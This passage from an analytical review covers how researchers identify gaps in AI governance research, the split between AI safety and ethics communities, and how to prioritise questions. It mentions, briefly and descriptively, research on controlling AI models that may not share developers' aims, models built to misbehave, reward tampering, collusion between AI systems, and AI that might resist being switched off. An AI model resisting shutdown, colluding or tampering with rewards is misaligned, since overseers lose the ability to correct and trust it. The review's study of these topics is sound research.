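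These scores can rank sectors but can't measure the size of a gap. A vulnerability rating and a share of documents are different kinds of quantity, and when a sector has the highest vulnerability to a risk, the divergence reaches zero only if every document on that risk mentions the sector. Hung and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also square each sector's 24 divergences before averaging them, so a divergence of −0.3, which means more attention than the rating suggests, raises the sector's score as much as one of +0.3. The count also gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order.

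Even a proven gap in policy would not establish a gap in research. Philosophers, for example, have written about AI welfare, but no federal document addresses it. If the research exists and legislators haven't used it, the problem is a lack of political support, and another paper may add little. Research can also be missing where there is plenty of policy. Many laws might require companies to audit their software for bias before anyone has studied whether such audits work.

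Both studies found poor coverage of finance. Strauss and colleagues found about 45 papers on it, only 18% of which counted as safety research. A closer search on finance therefore makes sense, and it would have to include the economics and banking journals that neither study covered.

### How much one boundary can matter

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer sorts 200 papers on AI policy into categories, and a panel of experts divides 100 points among the categories according to need. "Harm to users" has 10 papers (5%) and 20% of the need, while "Model behaviour" has 60 papers (30%) and 25% of the need. Dividing a category's share of the need by its share of papers gives a measure of neglect. A ratio above 1 means that the category gets less research than its share of the need warrants.

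The reviewer put 20 papers on chatbot flattery under model behaviour, because developers cause it through training. A colleague argues that they belong under harm to users, because users suffer the effects. Moving the papers to that category changes the results.

| | Harm to users | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original boundary | 20 / 5 = 4.0 | 25 / 30 = 0.8 |
| Papers moved, need unchanged | 20 / 15 = 1.3 | 25 / 20 = 1.3 |
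| Papers moved with 8 points of need | 28 / 15 = 1.9 | 17 / 20 = 0.9 |

The apparent gap shrinks from a factor of 4 to 1.3, although no papers have been added. Model behaviour now looks neglected too. Which row is right depends on how the experts classified flattery when they assigned the points. If they thought of it as a harm to users, the middle row is right, and the original result came from using different definitions for the papers and the need. If they counted it under model behaviour, its points should move with the papers, as in the last row. The reviewer therefore needs to show the experts the same definitions that the coders use.

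Real experts also rarely divide points in this way. They give ratings, and turning those into shares can badly distort them. In the Delphi study, level 3 physical harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, while level 4 went up to a million deaths. Treating the levels as amounts of need would give a level 4 risk a share only a third larger than that of a level 3 risk.

### Topics without sources

In his review for LawAI, Maas looks for gaps without counting publications. He lists topics that seem relevant to governing advanced AI and cites the literature he found on each. When he lists an actor or a lever without sources, he has found little or no work on it and suggests there may be a gap.

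A reviewer who doesn't derive every heading from existing papers can include one that nobody has written a paper for yet. Categories derived from existing papers are never empty, so they won't reveal a question that everybody has missed. However, an empty heading may only reflect the limits of one person's search. Maas estimates that he covered at most about 70% of the literature on many topics, and probably less.

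Suppose the review had a 70% chance of finding each paper, independently of the others. The chance that it would miss all n papers on a topic is then

0.3ⁿ,

which is 30% for one paper, 9% for two and under 3% for three. An empty heading would be fairly strong evidence that almost no work existed. But papers on the same topic tend to be missing for the same reason, for instance because they are all drafts that circulate privately or because they belong to a discipline the reviewer doesn't follow. Ten papers could then be as easy to miss as one. Maas's list is a good source of candidates, and anyone who wants to act on one of them needs to search again, not least because the review is from 2023.

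### Why a category may be empty

Research on some empty categories wouldn't change anyone's decision. Taxonomies with several dimensions automatically produce many of these. Crossing Hung and colleagues' 24 risks with their 14 sectors gives 336 combinations, and there is no obvious reason to write about some of them, such as AI welfare in the several sectors that the experts rated "not at all vulnerable" to it.

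Other questions matter but are intractable with the money, data or methods available. O'Brien and colleagues identified eight areas that specialists rated as highly important but didn't expect $10 million over two years to advance much. These areas involved either security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, or in-depth study of how models work. A larger and longer programme might achieve more. Time can also be the obstacle, as with the effects that today's systems will have decades from now, which Prunkl and Whittlestone called neglected.

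Researchers may also have studied a question under another name. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared papers from AI ethics and AI safety, and found that only the safety papers used terms for "out-of-distribution" errors, which are failures on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a face-recognition system works badly for people with dark skin because most of its training photographs showed people with light skin. A safety researcher might call this an out-of-distribution error, while an ethics researcher might call it bias. Someone who searched for only one of these terms would underestimate how much the problem has been studied.

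Finally, a category may look empty because the work in it is unpublished. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into 11 categories. It found no papers on multi-agent safety or on methods for controlling AI models that may not share their developers' aims. Companies might have kept such work private because it could help competitors or show attackers how to defeat safeguards, or because nobody wanted to write it up.

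Delaney and colleagues tried to correct for this by asking how much each kind of research would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or improve its products. Their final list of areas likely to progress slowly without outside support included only one of the two categories with no papers, multi-agent safety. It also included safety by design, which had two papers, and model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately built to misbehave so that researchers can study them), which had one. The correction is useful but indirect, since a company with an incentive to do research may not have done it.

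An apparent research gap is sometimes the result of a mistake. Delaney and colleagues had to correct an earlier version of their study because an error in their code had excluded relevant papers.

### From an empty category to a demonstrated gap

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* has a rule for recording empty categories of law that would also suit categories of research. Its researchers searched every type of official source with a fixed set of terms. They recorded a "confirmed absence" only if they had completed the search and an outside expert couldn't name anything they had missed. Otherwise, they recorded "coverage uncertain". South Africa had confirmed absences in all four areas of the study, because the only candidate was a draft policy that the government withdrew in April 2026. The study left out defence, where researchers can't tell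 whether rules are unpublished or don't exist.

For research, a comparable search would use the vocabulary of several disciplines and ask specialists about work in progress. Two people searching independently could also estimate how much they had both missed. If one finds n₁ papers, the other finds n₂, and m papers are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

If two searchers list 20 and 15 papers, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25 different papers between them, so about five are probably still missing. The true number could be higher, because both searchers would tend to overlook the same private drafts.

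A thorough search can show only that little work exists. To show that there is too little, a reviewer would have to name a decision that the answer could change, and someone who could plausibly make progress with the resources available. The result should also hold up when a second person codes the papers and when the category boundaries are changed within reason. In the invented example, the factor of 4 would not hold up. It also matters whether anyone else is about to do the work. Delaney and colleagues say their study can't identify good funding opportunities by itself, because it doesn't assess how promising each approach is or whether the research could do harm.

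Multi-agent safety comes closer to meeting these conditions than most of the candidates. None of the 80 company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted were about it, Strauss and colleagues found research on the safety of agents notably absent at the companies, and the specialists whom O'Brien and colleagues surveyed consistently ranked work on multi-agent interactions highly. The two counts are not fully independent, though, because Strauss and colleagues reused some of Delaney and colleagues' data. Delaney and colleagues also left out DeepMind papers on how AI agents interact in general, because they weren't specifically about safety. Neither count goes beyond March 2025, and AI agents have become much more common since then, so a funder would need a new count before treating the gap as current.

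The need for research on question C, how to verify a limit on training, is easier to state, because states are unlikely to accept a limit they can't check. Searching for existing research is harder, because the search would have to cover arms control, chip design and computer security, and intelligence agencies may have done relevant work that they will never publish. A reviewer could show at most that there is too little public research. That might be enough to justify funding public research, since a state is unlikely to trust an inspection method that only a rival's intelligence agency has been able to test.

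## Whether the labels divide researchers

Some research gaps may persist because the people who could fill them rarely work together. For about a decade, writers on AI have described two camps of researchers, one focused on near-term issues and the other on long-term issues. Several have worried that these labels help keep the camps apart.

### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, examined why presentists focus on existing AI and futurists on radically transformative AI. Baum drew on reading and on contact with both groups, and acknowledged that some experts favour attention to both kinds of AI.

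Futurists have two different motives. Some want to build a machine with general intelligence, one of the field's oldest ambitions, and accept that their work may have little immediate use. Others believe that all lives have equal value. Future people could greatly outnumber those alive now, so anything that might change the course of civilisation deserves attention, even if improbable or centuries away. By this standard, transformative AI should be weighed against nuclear war and global warming, and most near-term AI issues matter very little.

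Many presentists consider work on advanced AI speculative and untestable, and therefore poor science. They know that grand predictions have led to cycles of hype and disappointment, and some fear for their field's respectability. Those who work on social problems usually choose current ones, which officials and the public also care about most. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that "hand-wringing" over superintelligence was a distraction from sexism and racism in algorithms already in use.

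One of Crawford's examples was software for assessing criminals that led to harsher sentences for black Americans. Baum found it ironic that belief in equality is both a reason to oppose such software and the reason some futurists give the problem little attention. These futurists count future people equally too, and doubt that the problem will affect future people much.

Baum proposed a different division, between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. Presentists and futurists can belong to either group. Societalists could work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about social effects, do technical research that makes any AI safer, and develop policies that stay useful as AI changes. Baum suggested often starting with near-term issues because they attract more interest. Someone who takes up algorithmic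 bias may later begin to think about future generations, and officials who regulate today's AI gain expertise they will need later.

This would help with work that serves both purposes. It would help less when a funder can afford only one of two projects, such as one on hiring software and one on superhuman AI, because societalists still disagree about which effects matter most, as Baum accepts. Some of the shared policies are also very general. Baum's example of durable wording, "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", would give a court almost no guidance on question A.

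Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the split between short-term and long-term researchers a mistake. They argued that long-term researchers should pay attention to current choices of policies, research directions and partnerships because these could strongly affect long-term outcomes. Short-term researchers, in turn, could benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Someone studying question B, for instance, needs scenarios for how employers might use AI decades from now. Baum later also sought common ground by suggesting that both groups might care about medium-term AI.

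### Who writes papers with whom

These proposals assume that there are two groups to reconcile. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested a version of this by looking at who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords for AI safety or AI ethics, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers, each with a score:

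score = S / (S + E),

where S and E are the numbers of safety and ethics keywords that the paper matches. A score of 1 means "pure" safety, 0 means pure ethics, and anything between is mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors received scores based on all their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 people with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side, compared with about 50% if the sides were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random. Their percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the sides.

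Part of this separation comes from the method. Co-authors each receive their paper's score, so they tend to have similar scores however they chose each other. Someone whose papers are all pure safety cannot share a paper with someone whose papers are all pure ethics, so any link between the sides must involve an author with a mixed record, whom the calculation placed on one side or the other. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% had mixed records, 27% wrote purely on safety and 22% purely on ethics. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration among people who work exclusively on one subject, but that can't be right if so many authors work on both.

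They also compared the network with versions with randomly shuffled labels, and the real one was significantly more divided. But shuffling breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, so the comparison doesn't correct for the problem. A fairer test would score each pair of co-authors only on papers they didn't write together.

The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, account for 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a fragile elite. With shuffled labels, however, the figure is still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few very prolific collaborators, who would matter in this network wherever the boundary between the fields lay. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of co-authorship links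 within a field rose only to 85.8%.

They also measured how many pairs of authors were within five steps of each other. This was true of 16.9% of pairs with one author from each side, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. This suggests that ethics researchers are scattered as well as separate from safety researchers. By seven steps, the difference between same-side and cross-side pairs was no longer statistically significant.

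### What the two fields study

Researchers can work separately and still study the same problems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences in that field. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh combined an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

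| Mostly in ethics papers | In both | Mostly in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions that people can't challenge | Systems whose decisions nobody can explain | AI that improves itself |
| Software that manages workers | Misleading benchmarks | Collusion between AI systems |
| Collecting data without consent | Inadequate governance | Tampering with the rewards used in training |
| Unequal effects of climate and environmental damage | Malicious use | Catastrophic risks |

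Even on shared problems, ethics and safety researchers often study different questions. Ethics papers on governance tend to focus on who is liable and accountable for harm, while safety papers focus more on whether systems stay reliable throughout their use. Researchers in the two fields engage with each other most directly on how to get AI to follow human values, which both fields study. Some papers, for example, apply a safety technique for training models to an ethical question about whose values a model should follow. One person assigned risks and remedies to the papers from their titles and abstracts, without an independent check, so the overlap is better evidence that the fields share topics than of the exact size of those topics.

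Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used a language model to judge how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Of the rest, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 built a real connection and 32 confronted the other field.

The study defines disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but it measures only low scores. A paper on detecting errors in medical images may leave out AI safety because the topic isn't relevant. The 32 confrontational papers are under 1% of the total, which doesn't fit the image of two hostile fields. Of these, 26 were ethics papers, some of which argued that the focus on future catastrophe obscures present harm. Hostility may be more common on social media and in the online forums where many safety researchers write, which the study doesn't cover.

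Lack of contact can still leave problems unstudied. Of the 163 papers that engaged in one of these ways, only six addressed whether many AI systems could be dangerous together even if each was safe alone. This topic is close to multi-agent safety, one of the better-supported gaps found by earlier counts of company research.

### Why safety and ethics are imperfect stand-ins

Neither study sorted papers by time horizon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say the split between safety and ethics is "often a proxy" for the one between long-term risks and present harms, but many questions don't fit that pattern. Roytburg and Miller's keywords show this for the four example questions.

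| Question | Time horizon | Possible ethics keyword | Possible safety keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liability for chatbot harm | Near-term | "Vulnerable populations" | "Guardrails" |
| B. Algorithmic scoring and inequality | Current systems, effects over fifty years | "Algorithmic bias" | None obvious |
| C. Verifying a training limit | Depends on the forecast | "AI governance" | "AI arms race" |
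| D. Control of superhuman AI | Depends on the forecast | "Power asymmetry" | "Loss of control" |

A paper on question B would probably count as pure ethics, although it covers effects over half a century. A paper on C would also count as pure ethics if it used the phrase "AI governance" and no safety keyword, even if its author worried only about human extinction.

The names can also mislead. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) notes that some of the best-known moral philosophers working on AI are concerned mainly with the long term, so "ethics" is a poor name for the near-term camp. Using "safety" to refer only to extinction implies that discrimination is not a safety problem for the people it affects. "Near-term" can also suggest short-sightedness.

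Like the earlier counts of papers at technical conferences, Roytburg and Miller's sample also leaves out law and policy journals. More than three quarters of the sampled papers came from general conferences on machine learning or language processing. Two lawyers who disagree about question A could write together for years in law journals without appearing in the network.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety and ethics, including 25 whose main area was governance, and interviewed 17 of them. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less often than governance researchers did. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one research area. The groups gave similar ratings to the severity of four risks, from loss of skills to human extinction, though governance researchers thought the risks were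 more imminent.

This suggests that the sharper division is between technical researchers and everyone else, and that it concerns methods more than time horizon. For example, technical researchers saw less advantage than social researchers did in studying people directly instead of running automated tests. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together. Researchers who avoid the other field are unlikely to attend, so the survey probably understates the division.

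### Whether the labels cause the division

In "Bridging the gap" (2021), Stix and Maas warned that a perceived split between near-term and long-term researchers could become self-fulfilling, even if it began as a misunderstanding. A new researcher who hears that there are two camps may choose one, attend its conferences and never meet the other. Officials may then see the camps as rival interest groups and pay less attention to both. Stix and Maas thought this was urgent because AI policy was still flexible and would become harder to change.

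Prunkl and Whittlestone likewise thought the labels risked "fuelling conflict", because people who believe there are two opposed camps make unfounded assumptions about what the other side thinks. They saw the Etzioni exchange as an example. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* draws on political science to argue that when people sort themselves into exclusive groups, fewer of them share some views with each side, and the people who do can best explain one group to the other.

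These mechanisms are plausible, but the bibliometric studies can't confirm them. Researchers might work apart because they trained in different subjects, have different funders or think different problems are important, and the labels might describe a division that already existed. Ethics research grew partly out of work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology. Much of the safety community came from the rationalist and effective altruism movements, which have their own jargon and a blunter style of argument. People would probably have noticed these differences without the words "near-term" and "long-term".

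An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers could read the same project summary with the label "near-term", the label "long-term" or no label, and say whether they would join the project. If their answers differed depending on the label, the labels would be contributing to the division.

### Three historical cases and a proposed remedy

Stix and Maas support their warning with three earlier cases:

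- **Nanotechnology:** In 2003, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley had a public dispute about whether machines could build things molecule by molecule. It left the public with a crude picture of a divided field, and Stix and Maas think researchers missed a chance to promote responsible development together.
- **Recombinant DNA:** In 1975, scientists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Their openness encouraged an informed debate about the technology.
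- **Missile defence:** In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists opposed systems for shooting down nuclear missiles. They agreed on concrete goals and had contacts in the American government and among Soviet scientists. They helped to change officials' minds before the two countries signed a treaty limiting such systems in 1972.

The cases show that scientists can influence policy when they act together, but three examples chosen to illustrate a point can't show how often this happens. A fair test would also include united groups that failed and divided groups that succeeded. In 1946, for instance, atomic scientists shared an alarm about nuclear weapons, but this wasn't enough to bring the weapons under international control.

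The direction of cause is also uncertain. The opponents of missile defence may have been united because they already agreed about the technology, and governments had their own reasons to sign a treaty. In the nanotechnology case, nobody knows what policy a united field would have won. Above all, none of the cases tests whether labels create divisions, because they all concern what happens after a group has united or split.

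Stix and Maas propose a remedy from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. States did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The approach suits cases where action is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon. One candidate is policy against AI-generated disinformation, which near-term researchers may support to protect elections and long-term researchers may support because a society that can't agree on facts will handle advanced AI badly.

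Suppose both groups support a law that gives independent auditors access to AI models. One group wants to protect children from harmful chatbots, and the other wants inspectors to gain experience before states need to verify compliance with a limit on AI training. They can campaign for the law together. But if the auditors have money for only one set of tests, the groups may disagree about whether to test how models talk with teenagers or look for signs of dangerous capabilities.

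Stix and Maas acknowledge that the parties to an agreement may not know where it ends, and that by acting early they may cut short a discussion that would have led both to prefer a different policy. An agreement can also be too vague to commit anyone to anything, so they recommend keeping it to specific policies. For example, "auditors may test any model with more than a million users" is specific enough, unlike "companies should develop AI responsibly."

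### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Much of the hostility between the camps comes from the belief that attention to one problem takes attention away from the other. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that the essay *Big bang, low bar* disputes.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its current harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated statements about AI's ability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how large its impact would be.

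Reading about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe and, in the first experiment, more capable of causing immediate harm. The only real hint of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been due to chance. In every group in that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

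The results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence on the worry of many ethics researchers, who say that existential risk takes money and officials' time. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to divide a fixed budget between them, as funders do. The experiments also measured opinions just after participants saw a single set of headlines, while officials may hear the same message for years. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the paper's title.

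To test the claim about resources, researchers would need to track grants, staff and legislative time. Even then, an increase in spending on existential risk would count as distraction only if some of the money would otherwise have gone to present harms. A donor who gives to prevent human extinction might otherwise have funded pandemic prevention.

### Disagreements that should stay visible

Better labels would not remove every disagreement. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* identifies the probability of uncontrollable AI as the main one. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build it, while ethics researchers tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Someone who holds the second view has good reason to oppose large spending on the problem, whatever its label.

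In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found a similar split. In one cluster of beliefs, AI is a tool that people can always switch off, and in the other it is an agent that might resist. Respondents who were less worried about catastrophe also knew less about the main ideas in AI safety. This could mean that learning about the ideas changes minds, or that people who aren't worried don't read about them. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, so the survey can't show how common each view is.

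The survey shows that opinions don't divide neatly by time. 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both, perhaps because they thought less advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" clearly describes these people.

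*Why They Disagree* describes such disputes more usefully, by separating forecasts, facts and values. It traces the disagreement between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy mainly to different forecasts of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Evidence could eventually show which forecast is right. They also differ on whether the success of past safety measures is evidence about failures that can't be undone. In a debate about jobs, people also disagree about a question no forecast can answer, which is what society owes to workers who lose out from a change that benefits most people.

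Some critics reject any attempt at reconciliation. Those who believe that talk of extinction helps AI companies attract investment and shape regulation may see cooperation as contributing to the harm they study. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* suggests that many of these critics would cooperate if safety researchers acknowledged that such talk benefits companies, whether or not the risk is real. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also favour cooperation on shared problems, but accept that confrontation can expose assumptions and that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed similarly warned against expecting fields to "flatten their differences completely".

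Question C shows why these differences should be stated explicitly. A researcher who expects uncontrollable AI may accept an expensive inspection system to enforce a training limit, while one who thinks such AI is nearly impossible may see only new powers for governments and large companies. The two could still work together on a cheap and accurate way to check chips. But a paper that described their dispute as one between long-term and near-term priorities would hide their different assumptions about how likely uncontrollable AI is, which a government most needs to examine before it agrees to a limit.

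## How taxonomies are used to decide what to work on

After researchers work out what they disagree about, they still have to choose a question to study, and no funder can pay for every worthwhile project. A taxonomy lists the options but doesn't provide a way to compare them. The best-known method multiplies a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

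Holden Karnofsky developed the method around 2013 at the grant-maker that became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours gives a quantitative version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It defines each factor as a ratio:

- **Importance (or scale):** good done / share of the problem solved.
- **Tractability (or solvability):** share of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources.
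- **Neglectedness:** percentage increase in resources / extra person or dollar.

When someone multiplies the ratios, the middle terms cancel:

importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose doubling the research on a problem would solve 10% of it. If 10 people work on it now, one more increases the effort by 10% and solves about 1% of the problem. If 1,000 people work on it, one more solves about 0.01%. The reasoning is that people take the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for newcomers. 80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of effort solves about the same share of the problem.

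Problems differ enormously on these measures. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on reducing factory farming, which makes factory farming over 1,000 times more neglected. To keep the numbers manageable, 80,000 Hours uses a logarithmic scale on which two extra points mean a tenfold difference. The scores for the three factors can then be added instead of multiplied.

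A neglected problem isn't always a good choice. Ageing causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. People may also be doing much of the useful work under another name. Progress on ageing probably comes mostly from general biomedical research, and psychologists and product-liability lawyers contribute to question A, on chatbots that harm children, without thinking of their work as AI policy. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who work on a problem deliberately, and gives the problem a lower tractability score if others are already making most of the progress.

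Dafoe's agenda recommends the same three factors and gives signs of each. A question is more likely to be important if the answer would inform an urgent policy decision or reveal a consideration that changes how the overall problem is understood. It is more likely to be tractable if a researcher can describe a promising method for answering it, study it in isolation or reduce it to facts that someone can check. Questions tend to be neglected when nobody profits or gains power from the answer, or when they fall outside the traditional disciplines.

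Question C, on verifying a limit on AI training, is fairly tractable by these criteria because engineers can test whether a chip reports its location correctly. Question D, on who should control superhuman AI, is less tractable because its answer depends partly on values and partly on systems that nobody has observed.

Dafoe adds two personal factors, comparative advantage and interest. An engineer could write a decent paper on liability, but if few other people can test a chip's security, the engineer should probably work on that even if the liability question has the higher score. Interest matters because research is hard to do well without it. Dafoe's simplest advice is to start with whichever questions "most grab you". 80,000 Hours gives a similar bonus for personal fit and says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. If so, a researcher's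 fit can easily matter more than a moderate difference in score between two questions.

### Brundage's case for long-term work

In 2017, Brundage used much the same factors to argue that people should work on long-term AI policy, meaning issues that arise only or mainly with much more advanced AI. The argument has four premises:

- **Stakes:** Much more advanced AI would have larger and longer-lasting consequences.
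- **Development:** Ideas about long-term policy were less mature, so a new contribution would add more.
- **Neglect:** An estimated "less than 10%" of work on AI policy was specifically about highly capable future systems.
- **Urgency:** Solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to settle before people had fixed views and interests, and nobody could rule out sudden advances.

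Brundage concluded that work on long-term issues would probably do significantly more good, but also gave reasons to work on near-term ones. People who study an existing problem can be more confident that it is real and that their work helps. They also gain experience and credibility, and some of the same policy tools may apply to more powerful AI later. Brundage thought near-term work would be a useful or even necessary first step for many people.

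High stakes are a good reason to choose a problem only if the work has a reasonable chance of affecting the outcome. A problem a thousand times larger is no better a choice if each researcher's chance of helping is a thousand times smaller. The advantages of near-term work therefore matter beyond career planning, because they affect how likely the work is to help.

The premises about development and neglect also overlap. Long-term policy was undeveloped partly because few people had worked on it, so treating both as full advantages would count the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours warns that informal versions of the method can lead to this mistake. A field can also be undeveloped because it is difficult, and that difficulty would lower its score.

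The 10% figure was an estimate with no published count behind it, and shares can mislead here as they can in counts of papers. If long-term issues keep an 8% share while the field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000, the number working on them rises from 80 to 800. One more person then increases the effort by 0.125%, compared with 1.25% before.

The premise about urgency has held up best, because the forecasts for 2027 make it far more plausible that long-term issues will arrive before anyone has implemented a solution. The forecasts also weaken the case for taking a near-term job first to prepare, since there may be little time left afterwards.

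### How many people work in the field

The field is much larger than when Brundage wrote. In 2022, Clarke guessed that around 60 people were working on AI governance because they were concerned about AI's very long-term effects. A separate estimate that year was that about 100 full-time staff did non-technical work on AI safety, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. By September 2025, the same method gave a count of 489 non-technical staff at 45 organisations, along with about 620 people doing technical research. The number of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period.

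The 489 can't be compared directly with Clarke's 60, because it includes staff regardless of their motives. Only 161 of them work at organisations that the list classifies as research bodies, and another 50 work at the European AI Office, a public body. The true total could be higher, because the list leaves out Anthropic's policy staff while including those at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could also be lower. A researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff did work specifically relevant to transformative AI.

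Rough figures from 2026 suggest that the number of junior people in AI governance and policy is growing rapidly. About 15 to 20 fellowship programmes prepare people for this work, and a best guess is that several hundred people complete them each year. Experienced people are harder to find, especially those with both technical and policy skills. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, is less optimistic, suggesting that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But Olson is mainly concerned with how few AI company staff have safety roles, so the comparison is weak evidence about the number of governance researchers elsewhere.

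If about 100 people worked on governance in 2022 and 489 did in 2025, one more person now increases the workforce by about a fifth as much in percentage terms. That growth lowers the neglectedness score by 1.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, a substantial change but much smaller than the uncertainty about how much is at stake. The total also doesn't show which questions people study. Hundreds could join the field without any of them studying question B, on the effects of algorithmic scoring over fifty years.

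### Scoring the four questions

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. Importance is the good that a complete answer would do, in arbitrary units. The last column is importance times the share solved, divided by the number of researchers.

| Question | Importance | Share solved by doubling the research | Researchers now | Value of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liability for chatbot harm | 100 | 20% | 100 | 0.2 |
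| B. Algorithmic scoring and inequality | 300 | 5% | 30 | 0.5 |
| C. Verifying a training limit | 2,000 | 10% | 100 | 2.0 |
| D. Control of superhuman AI | 10,000 | 1% | 50 | 2.0 |

C and D tie because D is five times as important and has half as many researchers, but is only a tenth as tractable. These scores do not yet account for time. An answer does no good if it arrives too late, or if later researchers would have found it soon enough anyway. The next table therefore multiplies each score by the chance (in brackets) that research started in 2026 makes a difference.

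The slow plan for C has a lead time of 12 years and includes new chips and a treaty. The fast plan takes two years and relies on sending inspectors to the largest data centres.

| Question | Superhuman AI in 2045, slow plan | Superhuman AI in 2029, slow plan | Superhuman AI in 2029, fast plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 (50%) | 0.10 (50%) | 0.10 (50%) |
| B | 0.30 (60%) | 0.05 (10%) | 0.05 (10%) |
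| C | 1.20 (60%) | 0.04 (2%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| D | 0.40 (20%) | 0.80 (40%) | 0.80 (40%) |

If superhuman AI arrives in 2045, the order is C, D, B, A. If it arrives in 2029, D becomes the best choice because later researchers wouldn't have time to take it up. C falls from first to last because the slow plan would finish nine years too late. B also falls, since employers may soon have few human applicants to score. Cutting C's lead time to two years puts it back at the top, but if crude inspections solved only half as much of the problem, C would score 0.5 and D would stay ahead.

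A researcher who is unsure about the date can average the columns. Let p be the probability of 2029, with 2045 as the only alternative. The slow plan for C then scores higher than D if

1.2(1 − p) + 0.04p > 0.4(1 − p) + 0.8p,

which is true when p is below about 51%. Two people could agree about everything else in the tables and still choose different questions because one gives 2029 a 40% chance and the other 60%.

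The importance of D is even harder to judge. If it were 1,000 instead of 10,000, D would come last in the 2045 column, and if it were 100,000, D would come first by a wide margin. Few people could credibly estimate the value of good institutions for superhuman AI to within a factor of ten. The calculation is therefore more useful for showing which assumptions affect the choice than for making it.

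### Choosing without strategic clarity

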